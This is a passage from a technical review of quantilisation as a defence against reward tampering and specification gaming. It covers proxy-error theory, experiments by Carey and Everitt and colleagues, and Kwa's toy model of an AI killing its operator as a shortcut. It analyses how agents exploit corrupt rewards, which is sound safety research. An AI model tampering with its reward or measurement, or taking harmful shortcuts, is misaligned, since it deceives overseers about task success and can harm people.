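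With w = 0.05, it picks a good plan instead, but the adversary can still target any single choice. A hidden loss of 0.9 on a plan with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 uses up only 0.0009 of k, yet the system incurs the full loss every time. A larger w only changes which plan the adversary needs to corrupt. Penalties on the divergence between two whole distributions, which developers commonly use when training language models, avoid this particular fault because the best policy under such a penalty can be random.

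### How the proxy's errors must be distributed

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked how the gap between proxy score and true value must be distributed for quantilising to succeed. The distribution is favourable when most plans have modest scores and small gaps, a smaller group has high scores and still small gaps, and a much smaller group has the highest scores and very large gaps. The 1,000 plans are distributed this way.

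Quantilising can still fail in this arrangement if q is too large or too small, as it did earlier with q = 0.5 and q = 0.001. In a worse arrangement, every high-scoring plan has a large gap. For example, if the 99 good plans were ordinary, no value of q would do better than imitation. Armstrong blames such a failure on a terrible choice of proxy.

Armstrong also suggests ensuring that some safe plans score highly. The designers could ask an AI to make a single paperclip, cap its score at the value of one paperclip, and leave suitable tools within reach. If one safe plan earns nearly the full score, many similar plans probably do too. In the 1,000-plan example, capping the score at 0.90 makes the tampering plan tie with the good ones. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 then tampers 1% of the time instead of 10%. Safe plans must be able to reach the cap, though. With a cap of 0.95, the tampering plan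 would still rank first.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give this question a mathematical form. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They calculate the average true value of the options in the top fraction by proxy score, which is what a quantiliser would obtain. They mostly assume that the errors are independent of true value, and find that the result depends on how common very large errors are:

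- If true value and the errors both follow normal distributions, average true value keeps rising as the fraction shrinks.
- If true value has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, average true value rises and then levels off.
- If true value has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors much less rare, average true value rises and then falls sharply. It ends at the average for options chosen without any selection.

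El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value across all options, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest fraction would be about the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can set this minimum too high. For the 1,000 plans, the correlation is about 0.985, which gives a smallest q of about 0.18. True success is about 0.63 at that q, but 0.891 at q = 0.1.

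Tampering probably breaks the assumption of independence, because a plan that corrupts the measurement can score well without doing the task. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which worse options are more prone to extreme errors. The average true value of the top-scoring fraction falls without limit as the fraction shrinks, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, studied two more kinds of dependence. In the first, with normal distributions and true value varying more than the errors, stronger selection still improved true value. In the second, large errors tended to occur where true value was low, and selection drove true value towards its minimum of zero.

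A limit on correlation can also replace Carey's limits on individual plans. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) look for the policy with the best worst-case result over every true reward that has a given average, spread and correlation with the proxy under a reference policy. For the 1,000 plans, their formula guarantees a true success of about 0.888 at q = 0.1, close to the actual 0.891, and roughly zero for the maximiser. As in Carey's analysis, an action that the reference policy never takes can be arbitrarily bad.

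The correlation is as hard to measure as k. If a sample did not include the tampering plan, the proxy and true success would correlate perfectly in that sample, and maximising would be the best choice under the formula.

### Carey's experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a maximiser could exploit. All three involved specification gaming rather than tampering.

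| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

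Each demonstration was a recording of a person playing. Carey's figure for Hopper may be wrong, because the two contributions listed in the paper, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735.

Carey trained the imitator by behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to copy the action a person took in each situation. The quantilisers learned in the same way, but only from the top fraction q of the recordings, ranked by the proxy. For each task, the maximiser was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper's text gives values of q between 0.125 and 0.5, but its results figure gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each quantiliser. The figure is more likely to be right, since the discussion of results also mentions q = 0.01.

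The quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three tasks. Everitt and colleagues had already reported a similar advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning in small grid worlds.

The comparison with imitation was much less favourable. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q were not much better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilising outperformed the "baselines", which is true of the maximisers but not of imitation.

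Video Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. The poor result there doesn't refute the theory, which guarantees a minimum true reward but not an improvement over imitation. The trained systems may also have been poor quantilisers. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the proxy score rose as q fell, as it should, but Carey found no clear trend in Video Pinball. Carey notes that the systems had only samples from the base distribution and learned an approximation of its top fraction.

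A shortage of data may explain part of this. With q = 0.01, about 38 recordings remained in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Researchers who use the same procedure with correct rewards have run into similar trouble:

- *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) points out that cloning the top fraction throws away whatever the other recordings could teach.
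- *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) found in a synthetic problem that stricter selection made the results less biased but more variable, so the best cut-off depended on the amount of data.
- *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compared cloning the best recordings with cloning all of them on four robot tasks. Using all of them gave a higher average score every time, for example 0.818 against 0.723 for the best half in picking up and placing objects, though the scores varied widely between trials.
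- *Decision Transformer* (2021) found that cloning the top fraction could match or beat other methods when data was plentiful.

Carey's results therefore support quantilising over maximising a faulty proxy, but give only weak evidence that it improves on imitation.

### Later experiments

No later experiment appears to have compared quantilisers directly with imitators under a deliberately faulty reward. The nearest tests use penalties for departing from a base policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents with two kinds of penalty. One applied to differences in the choice of action in each situation, and the other to differences in occupancy, meaning how often the agent reaches each situation and what it does there. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

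| Task | Base policy | Maximising the proxy | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The tomato task is close to reward tampering, because the robot can stand in a sprinkler from which all the plants appear to be watered. Maximising the proxy was worse than following the base policy in every task, and the occupancy penalty was better than both. The action penalty did not improve on the base policy in two tasks. In glucose monitoring, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time chose actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

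These figures use the best penalty strength for each method. Liu and colleagues object that Laidlaw's group tuned the method using the true reward, which designers can't do when they don't know it. Liu and colleagues tuned their own method for the worst case, and it had better worst-case results than the occupancy penalty across the same kinds of task.

Some later work strengthens the case for staying close to good data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) found that agents trained only on recorded data often performed well and safely even when every reward was zero or had the wrong sign. The algorithms were pessimistic about anything outside the data, so the choice of data still guided the agents.

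The most recent evidence favours a compromise between imitation and maximising. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026) tested a robot controller that generates 75 candidate actions and scores them with an imperfect predictor. The controller drew a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely, instead of always taking the top one. The best settings raised safe task completion by 8 to 9 percentage points over the unsteered policy's 43.8%. When the draw favoured high scores only slightly, most of this gain disappeared. The method weights candidates by score and has no fixed cut-off, so the result supports the idea behind quantilising but does not test its guarantee.

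## The objection that hard tasks need improbable plans

The robot controller in that test already completed nearly half of its tasks safely without steering, but a very capable system would be most valuable for tasks that people almost never complete, such as curing cancer. A base distribution modelled on people gives successful plans for such a task a tiny probability, so a quantiliser will usually draw a plan that fails unless q, the fraction of plans it keeps, is also tiny. The cap of 1/q then provides very little protection. If q is one in a billion, a kind of tampering that people attempt one time in a million could happen every time.

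In a reply to Alex Altair's question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution* (2023), one respondent accepts quantilising for jobs like stacking blocks but not for curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. For those harder jobs, the respondent argues, "You want the AI to do something unlikely", so designers can't also confine it to likely things. The proof of the cap still holds, but how small q has to be depends on the task.

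### When a suitable quantile fraction exists

Let s be the probability under γ of a good plan, meaning one that does the task well enough to be worth having. Suppose that tampering plans rank first, good plans next and all other plans last, as in the 1,000-plan example. Two requirements follow:

- The quantiliser tampers with probability ε/q (or always, if q is below ε). For safety, ε must be much smaller than q.
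- The quantiliser draws a good plan with probability at most s/q. To be useful, q must be no larger than roughly s.

Together these give the working condition

ε ≪ q ≲ s.

Some q satisfies the condition only if good plans are much more common than tampering plans under γ. The natural choice is q = ε + s, which keeps exactly the tampering plans and the good plans. The system then tampers with probability ε/(ε + s). No value of q raises the ratio of good draws to tampering draws above s/ε, its value under γ.

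The table keeps the base tampering rate at 1 in 1,000 and makes the task harder.

| Base probability of a good plan (s) | q = ε + s | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 91% |

To keep the chance of tampering at 1%, good plans must be 99 times as common as tampering plans. If people complete a task once in a million attempts, they must tamper no more than about once in 100 million. Success can be rare as long as tampering is much rarer. For example, q can be one in a million if tampering happens once in a trillion attempts.

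The condition is stricter than necessary when some tampering plans rank low. If every good plan outranked every tampering plan, any q up to s would be safe, but a maximiser would also be safe, so quantilising would be unnecessary.

### Ten choices against four

Suppose honest success takes ten deliberate choices, each with a probability of 1 in 10 under γ, and tampering takes four such choices. Then s is 10⁻¹⁰ and ε is 10⁻⁴. Both kinds of plan always score as successes, and every other plan scores 0. Among plans drawn from γ that score as successes, only about one in a million is honest.

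No value of q here both keeps tampering rare and makes honest success likely. With q = 10⁻⁴, nearly every draw tampers. Raising q to 0.01 reduces tampering to 1% of draws, but honest success happens once in 100 million draws, and almost all the other draws achieve nothing. For the system to succeed honestly about 99% of the time, tampering would have to take twelve choices, two more than the task.

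For hard tasks, a tampering plan may well need fewer choices than an honest one. The number of choices in an honest plan depends on the task, while tampering depends on how well people have protected the measurement. A cure for cancer is much harder to find than a better treatment for a cough, but falsifying trial results may be about equally hard in both cases. Designers who want to quantilise over harder tasks must therefore make tampering harder at the same pace.

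### Kwa's harmful shortcut

In the ten-choice case, tampering replaces the work, whereas *The murderous shortcut* (Thomas Kwa, 2024) models a harmful act that makes the rest of the work easier. An AI has N steps to build a Lego tower of N bricks, with a human operator present. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or kills the operator and places a normal brick with probability p; otherwise it does nothing. Safety training has reduced p to 10⁻²⁰. Kwa then conditions on the tower being finished, as a quantiliser does if it keeps only the plans that meet a specification.

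In one version of the game, both kinds of brick are acceptable. Killing the operator is then one more way to place a brick, and the probability that a tower of N bricks was finished without any killing is 1/(1 + 2p)ᴺ. This probability stays above one half until the tower has about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ bricks.

In the other version, the operator knocks the tower over if the AI places a wobbly brick. While the operator is alive, only normal bricks count. After a killing, both kinds count, which doubles the chance of success at every remaining step. Adding up the cases in which the killing comes at the first step, the second and so on gives the odds of a killing, given a finished tower:

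4p × ((2 + 4p)ᴺ − 1)/(1 + 4p), or about 4p × 2ᴺ.

The probability of a killing is about 1 in 22,000 with 50 bricks, about 60% with 65 bricks, and more than 99.9% with 75 bricks. Kwa estimates that a tower of 1,000 bricks would require p to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which no safety training could achieve.

The cap of 1/q always holds, but it is useless here. Under the base distribution, the AI finishes a 75-brick tower honestly about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts, so q has to be far smaller than the tiny probability of a killing. The ten-choice case fails for the same reason, but the advantage of tampering there is fixed at a million to one. In Kwa's second version, the advantage doubles with every brick, so a good safety record on 50-brick towers wouldn't reveal the danger at 75 bricks.

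The tower really is standing at the end, so Kwa's harmful act isn't reward tampering. It would be closer to tampering if the operator were an inspector who rejects poor work, and the AI disabled the inspection so that poor work counted as success. Kwa found similar results in several variants, including one where the AI can kill only at the first step and one where it solves a maze with a shortcut. Kwa expects the same of other acts that increase an AI's power, such as copying itself onto 1,000 servers. But Kwa calls the model "mostly just interesting", and it leaves out human oversight and the AI's own tendencies in choosing plans.

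### A maximiser with a few bits of choice

One critic stated the objection in terms of information. A maximiser that can output only n bits has at most 2ⁿ plans to choose from, and the critic argued that a quantiliser is practically equivalent to a maximiser limited to log₂(1/q) bits. That limit is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = one in a million.

The first half of the argument shows that the limited maximiser can match the quantiliser. It uses a fixed pseudo-random procedure that lists plans as if drawing them from γ. On average, one in every 1/q plans belongs to the top fraction q, so such a plan almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 1/q. The maximiser only has to output that plan's position in the list, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant.

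The other half of the argument concerns the best plan that the maximiser can specify in n bits. If γ favours plans with short descriptions, it gives this plan a probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantiliser with q of about that size will draw a plan that scores at least as well. The critic concluded that quantilising is no better than restricting an AI's output, an approach that researchers at MIRI had considered and found unsatisfactory.

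In the ten-choice case, each choice takes log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Tampering takes 13.3 bits and honest success takes 33.2, so a system with 20 bits can tamper but can't do the task.

The usual reply is that a quantiliser is safe or capable only relative to its base distribution γ. Suppose γ consists of random motor commands for a coffee-making robot. Almost all of them make the robot twitch on the floor, so a quantiliser needs an extremely small q to get any coffee. Now suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee about half the time. A quantiliser with q = 0.25 over their behaviour outperforms them while using only two bits of choice. It amounts to an imitator of people plus a powerful optimiser that chooses only two bits of the imitator's random seed.

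A better base distribution also changes the ten-choice case. If competent people make each honest choice with probability 0.9 and each tampering choice with probability 1 in 1,000, honest success takes about 1.5 bits and tampering about 40. With q = 0.35, the system would almost always succeed and would tamper about three times in a trillion. In Kwa's tower, if the base policy places a normal brick 99% of the time and a wobbly one 0.5% of the time, with p unchanged, a killing becomes more likely than not after about 8,100 bricks instead of 65. The odds still grow exponentially, but much more slowly.

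The equivalence also applies only to how well the two systems score. In the 1,000-plan example, a maximiser with a fixed list of ten plans tampers every time if the tampering plan is on the list, while a quantiliser with q = 0.1 tampers 1% of the time.

### The price of the guarantee

The behaviour of competent people is a good base distribution for tasks that competent people can do. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a quantiliser that samples from a model of human behaviour. A single sample is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Halving q adds only one bit of selection but doubles both the cap on risk and the number of samples needed to find a plan in the top fraction q. Jermyn also worries that, as q becomes very small, the model might go from imitating a good biologist to imitating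 a brilliant one, and then to imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant biologist.

A commenter replied that quantilising was meant to be safer than other kinds of system when the base distribution is safe and the task requires little filtering, and was never meant to make such models safer. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the hardest tasks.

Kosoy argues, as Carey reports in *When to use quantilization*, that different values of q give the best available trade-offs between proxy score and guaranteed protection from hidden loss. If so, a quantiliser must give up some capability to get that protection.

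Taylor offered the method only for "limited optimization", and MIRI accepts that using good but not maximally good plans reduces "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable AI. As Carey reads Taylor, one condition is that performing some small factor 1/q better than a human demonstrator is enough. With q = 0.1, the system does about as well as a person would on the best tenth of their attempts. That may be valuable for running a warehouse, but it won't produce a cure for cancer if even the best tenth of a person's attempts would all fail.

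Taylor suggested a way to increase the benefit without a proportional increase in harm. In "targeted-impact" quantilising, designers specify a restricted domain in which the system must have low impact, and allow it a larger effect elsewhere. Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from, since the resulting algorithm appeared the same as before, and asked for a clearer explanation.

### Discarding the very top

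If tampering plans have the highest scores, the system could discard them. Altair asked why a quantiliser doesn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the plan at the 99th.

In the 1,000-plan example, Altair's first suggestion works. Discarding the top 1% removes the tampering plan and nine good ones. The system then samples from the other 90 good plans, so it never tampers, and its true success is 0.90, compared with 0.891 for an ordinary quantiliser with q = 0.1.

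Discarding the top ten plans works because the tampering plan scores higher than every honest plan. If its reported probability of success were 0.89 instead of 0.99, it would rank just below the good plans. Discarding the top ten would then remove only good plans, and the system would tamper once in 90 draws instead of once in 100. Capping the score at 0.90, as Armstrong suggested, has a similar result, because discarding ten of the tied plans at random leaves the probability of tampering at 1%.

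More generally, let t be the share of probability the system discards from the top. The system then samples from a band with base probability q − t, so a plan in the band can become up to 1/(q − t) times as likely as under γ. The bound on tampering rises from ε/q to ε/(q − t), and the average proxy score falls. An adversary who knew the rule would place the proxy's errors inside the band. If the designers know only that the average error is at most 0.01, the guaranteed true success is about 0.79 with the top 1% removed and 0.80 without. Taking the single plan at the 99th percentile is worse, because the adversary can put the whole error on that plan.

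Hard tasks make the cut-off especially difficult to place. In the ten-choice case, suppose tampering plans score slightly higher than honest ones. Discarding the top 10⁻⁴ of the distribution and sampling from the next 10⁻¹⁰ would then give honest success every time. But the designers would need to know the base tampering rate to within about one part in a million. The system would tamper if they discarded too little and fail if they discarded too much.

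Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who answered Altair's question, described a case in which discarding the top-scoring plans is optimal. In this case, the proxy score is true value plus an error, very large errors are fairly common, and the designers know the distributions of true value and error. They can then calculate which percentile has the highest expected true value and always choose the plan there, so they don't need randomness. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case, the average true value of the top fraction eventually falls, which shows why the best percentile may lie below the top.

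Gillen's team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, worked through examples of this in the *AISC team report* (2023). In one, true values are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and each plan's error is normally distributed with its own randomly drawn spread. Plans with very high scores are mostly those whose errors have a large spread. Expected true value is highest at scores fairly close to zero and falls back towards the overall average as scores rise. In another example, the errors come from three sources with different averages, and expected true value rises and falls several times as scores rise. Removing the top-scoring plans would not be enough there, because some misleading scores are in the middle of the range.

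An agent that knew the correct distributions could avoid all these traps by maximising expected true value given the score. The team doubts that a real agent could know them. If its estimates were wrong, it would again be maximising a faulty proxy. Gillen also warned Altair that the best percentile can be sensitive to small mistakes, particularly about the distribution of true value.

### Gillen's soft optimisation

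Gillen's own proposal chooses the amount of optimisation according to how well the designers know the proxy. It uses a learned model that gives each plan a range of possible true values, with probabilities, instead of a single score. The procedure then has three parts:

1. Test the model on plans drawn from γ whose results people have evaluated. This gives a limit on how badly the model predicts true value on average under γ.
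2. Consider every assignment of true values to plans that is consistent with this limit.
3. Choose the probabilities for drawing each plan that give the highest expected true value in the worst of these cases.

The designers no longer pick q by hand. As their evidence about the proxy improves, the calculation permits stronger selection. Gillen ran it on a toy problem with 40 possible policies and got solutions equivalent to q values from 0.63 down to 0.02.

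Gillen later discovered that Taylor's proof about an adversary who chooses the proxy's errors was very similar. Under Taylor's limit on the average error, the best rule is always a quantiliser. Gillen's limit also depends on how uncertain the model is about each plan, and under it the best rule sometimes discards the top of the ranking because the estimates there are too noisy. Discarding the top can therefore have a guarantee, but only if the model assigns high uncertainty to the high scores that are unreliable. If it assigned little uncertainty to the tampering plan's score of 0.99, its estimate would give no reason to discard that plan.

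Alex Turner and Garrett Baker questioned whether any suitable quantile exists if the base distribution treats all plans as equally likely. Gillen answered that a suitable quantile does exist if knowledge of true value is good enough. He conceded, however, that a tight limit would be hard to obtain for this distribution and that finding useful plans would take very strong selection. Gillen also accepts that the approach will "strongly limit capabilities" until methods for learning human values improve greatly.

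For hard tasks, the calculation may lead the system to do nothing. In the ten-choice case, the average error under γ is 10⁻⁴ from tampering alone. If the designers can only show that the average error is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, the guarantee from Taylor's formula is negative for every q, so the system declines the task.

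## What is sampled: states, plans or routes

In the ten-choice case, tampering was too common among the plans for any quantile fraction to work. How common it is depends partly on what the system draws from. A house may have only one shower that short-circuits the cleaning robot's reward sensor, but hundreds of routes may lead to it. The robot will rarely draw the shower if it is choosing a place to stand, but many of the options may end there if it is choosing a route.

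Everitt and colleagues analysed both kinds of sampling in their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels. They also compared quantilising with another remedy, in which the agent gets feedback about a state while it is in a different state.

### The corrupt-reward model

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of a set of states, such as a position in a house, and receives a reward that depends on the state. Each action moves the agent to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

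The corrupt-reward model splits this reward in two. The true reward is the state's true value, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward in state s = C(s, true reward in state s).

The true and observed rewards both lie between 0 and 1. In most states the function leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it makes the observed reward 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent knows which state it is in and sees the observed reward, which serves as its proxy score. The model covers faulty sensors, hijacked reward channels and badly chosen objectives, because only the difference between the two rewards matters.

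Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. They take the worst case over all the environments the agent might be in.

Without some limit on corruption, no agent can do well in every environment. The worst-case regret of any policy (a rule for choosing actions) is at least half that of the worst possible policy (the paper's "no free lunch" theorem). The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every state's true reward is 1 minus the original but the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, so if it earns a true reward of x per step in one, it earns 1 − x in the other.

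Suppose the best policy in some environment earns 0.9 per step and the worst earns 0.1. The same is true in the mirror-image environment, where an agent that earns x per step in the original earns 1 − x. The agent's regrets in the two environments are 0.9 − x and 0.9 − (1 − x). These add up to 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more, which is half the regret of the worst policy.

Three assumptions make progress possible:

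- At most m states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in a state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half the states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that the observed reward is never far from the true one, though it might seem more natural. It fails in all their examples, where a corrupt state gives a high observed reward and little or no true reward.

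Even under the three assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose 0.999 of a possible 1 at every step when there are 1,000 states. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best on the evidence. But another environment produces exactly the same observations, and in that environment the chosen state has the minimum true reward and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. Two corrupt states are enough for this to happen.

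### Drawing a state at random

The simplest quantiliser in the paper explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Taylor's version instead weights the options by a trusted distribution γ.

Write |S| for the number of states. The guarantee takes three steps:

1. High rewards are common, so at least (1 − δ)|S| states reach the threshold.
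2. At most m of those states are corrupt, so the agent draws a corrupt state with probability at most m/((1 − δ)|S|).
3. A corrupt state may have a true reward of 0, but an honest state in the draw has a true reward of at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)|S|)).

Raising δ improves the honest states in the draw but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(m/|S|), which gives an expected true reward of at least (1 − √(m/|S|))². Since no agent can earn more than 1 per step,

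average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/|S|))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.968. The agent then draws a corrupt state at most 3.2% of the time, and its average regret is at most about 0.06.

This is the usual ε/q bound with a particular choice of q. The fraction of states that are corrupt, m/|S|, is the base tampering rate ε, and the recommended threshold keeps at least a fraction √ε of the states. The probability of tampering is therefore at most ε/√ε = √ε. To halve this bound, the designers must make corrupt states four times as rare.

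Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser prefers. If they were scattered at random, it would achieve nothing, because a fixed choice would be just as unlikely to hit one. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. Shuffling the input first protects the algorithm against someone who supplies one of those inputs.

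The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that high rewards are common. Suppose each plan in the 1,000-plan example were a state in which the agent could stay. One state in 1,000 is corrupt, so the recommended threshold is 0.968. Only the tampering plan scores that high, so the agent tampers every time. The assumption fails here because it allows at most 31% of plans to score below 0.31, and 900 of the 1,000 score 0.30. With a quantile fraction of 0.032, the agent would instead keep the top 32 plans and tamper about 3% of the time.

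### Many plans through one corrupt state

Most agents can't earn much by staying in one place. A cleaning robot has to move around, so it must choose a whole policy, which is one form of plan. The obvious extension is to rank policies by observed reward and draw one from the highest-ranked ones.

Everitt and colleagues point out that quantilising over policies can fail completely. Suppose the agent can reach and leave one corrupt, high-reward state in many ways. Each way is a different policy, and all of them score highly because of that state. If honest policies score lower, the top of the ranking contains only policies that tamper, so a random draw from it always selects one of them.

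Replacing the single tampering plan in the 1,000-plan example with 200, one for each route to the shower, gives 1,199 plans. If they all count equally, the top tenth consists of about 120 plans, all of which lead to the shower. The system therefore tampers every time, although the house still has only one corrupt state.

The failure comes from counting the plans equally. If γ gave the 200 routes together the same 1 in 1,000 probability that the single tampering plan had, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would still tamper only 1% of the time. A system that lists policies and draws from them uniformly lacks this protection.

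Two common ways of adding randomness have the same weakness. Soft-max picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value. ε-greedy usually picks the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally picks one at random (here ε is the rate of random actions, not the base tampering rate). Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which one leads to an honest state worth 0.9 and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

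Of the 100 actions, 99 lead to the corrupt state and one leads to the honest state. Soft-max choice gives each of the 99 slightly more probability than the honest action, so it reaches the honest state less than 1% of the time. ε-greedy choice favours one of the 99, and its random actions nearly always lead to the corrupt state too. More randomness can't fix this, since even a fully random agent would choose the honest action only once in 100 steps on average. A quantiliser that samples between the two states picks each half the time and earns 0.45 on average. If it sampled uniformly from the 100 actions instead, it would do as badly as the other methods.

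### Disjoint sources of reward

The paper's fix is to sample from policies that earn their rewards from different states. It applies when every policy eventually spends a fixed share of its time in each state, regardless of where the agent started. A state's contribution to a policy is that share multiplied by the state's observed reward. For example, if a policy loops through four states and two of them have an observed reward of 1, each of those two contributes 1/4.

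A set of k states supports a policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ/k. In the loop, the two paying states support the policy at level 1/2. The general quantiliser then works as follows:

1. Estimate the reward of every policy and the contribution of every state to it.
2. Choose policies and supporting sets so that no two sets share a state, and so that the sets cover as many states as possible.
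3. Draw one state uniformly from all the sets combined.
4. Follow the policy whose set contains that state.

The shower can now belong to only one set, so its reward can bring at most one of the 200 routes into the draw. The method also favours policies with many sources of reward. A policy with ten supporting states is ten times as likely to be drawn as a policy with one, and it is much less likely that all ten states are corrupt than that a single one is.

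Let n be the number of states in all the sets combined. If j of a policy's k supporting states are corrupt, the policy still earns a true reward of at least δ(1 − j/k). The agent follows that policy with probability k/n. Adding up over the policies gives an expected true reward of at least δ(1 − m/n), and so

average regret ≤ 1 − δ(1 − m/n).

This bound is often weak because travelling takes time. If a robot spends 90% of its time in states that give no reward, its average reward can't exceed 0.1. No set can then support its policy at a level above 0.1, and the bound on regret is no better than 0.9. Part of the weakness comes from comparing the robot with an agent that earns 1 at every step. If the best honest policy in the house averages only 0.1, a guarantee close to 0.1 is good, even though the regret bound is poor.

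A policy can also earn true reward and still tamper, because one supported by honest states may visit the shower on its way between them. Such visits don't affect the proof, since no state has a true reward below 0. But if a visit did lasting damage, for instance by preventing people from repairing the sensor, the bound would not account for it.

Everitt and colleagues offer the general quantiliser for theoretical purposes only. Its first step is to evaluate every policy, and even a grid of 25 tiles with five possible actions on each has 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies that fix one action per tile.

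### The gridworld results

The paper's experiments used a grid of this size, on which the agent could move in four directions or stay put. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had an observed and true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for 1 million cycles. The experiments compared the quantilisers with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action, and with a soft-max version of it.

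The table gives the average true reward. The last row is calculated for an even draw among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
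| Even draw (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92 in every set-up. With four goal tiles, the quantilisers observed about the same reward but earned over 70 times as much true reward as Q-learning, close to what would be expected from an even draw. Their results varied widely between runs, because a run that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost no true reward.

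The results with one goal tile don't fit the theory. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so the choice of δ should make no difference, and an even draw between them would earn about 0.45. At δ = 0.8, the theorem's recommended value for one corrupt state in 25, the quantiliser earned only 0.049, while an agent that drew a tile at random from the whole grid and stayed there would average 0.128. Luck can't account for the shortfall, since the average of 100 even draws would rarely fall below 0.35. Everitt and colleagues note that the best δ varied with the number of goal tiles, but they don't explain the shortfall.

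The conference version of the paper gives results only for four goal tiles, where different values of δ performed similarly. Everitt and colleagues warn in it that losses may be much larger when high-reward states are scarce. Scarcity explains a fall from 0.72 to 0.45, but not the further fall to 0.049. The gridworld, like Carey's later experiments, therefore gives good evidence that quantilisers can beat maximisers, but much less evidence that an implemented quantiliser behaves as the theorem describes.

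### Feedback from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the sensor reads 1 in the shower, nothing the robot observes elsewhere will contradict the reading. Decoupled feedback removes this restriction by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

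Everitt and colleagues assume that a corrupt state can garble any report that the agent receives there, but that reports received in other states are accurate. The agent can then learn every true reward, provided that each state meets one of two conditions:

- The agent can receive a report about it in a state that the designers know to be safe, such as the laboratory.
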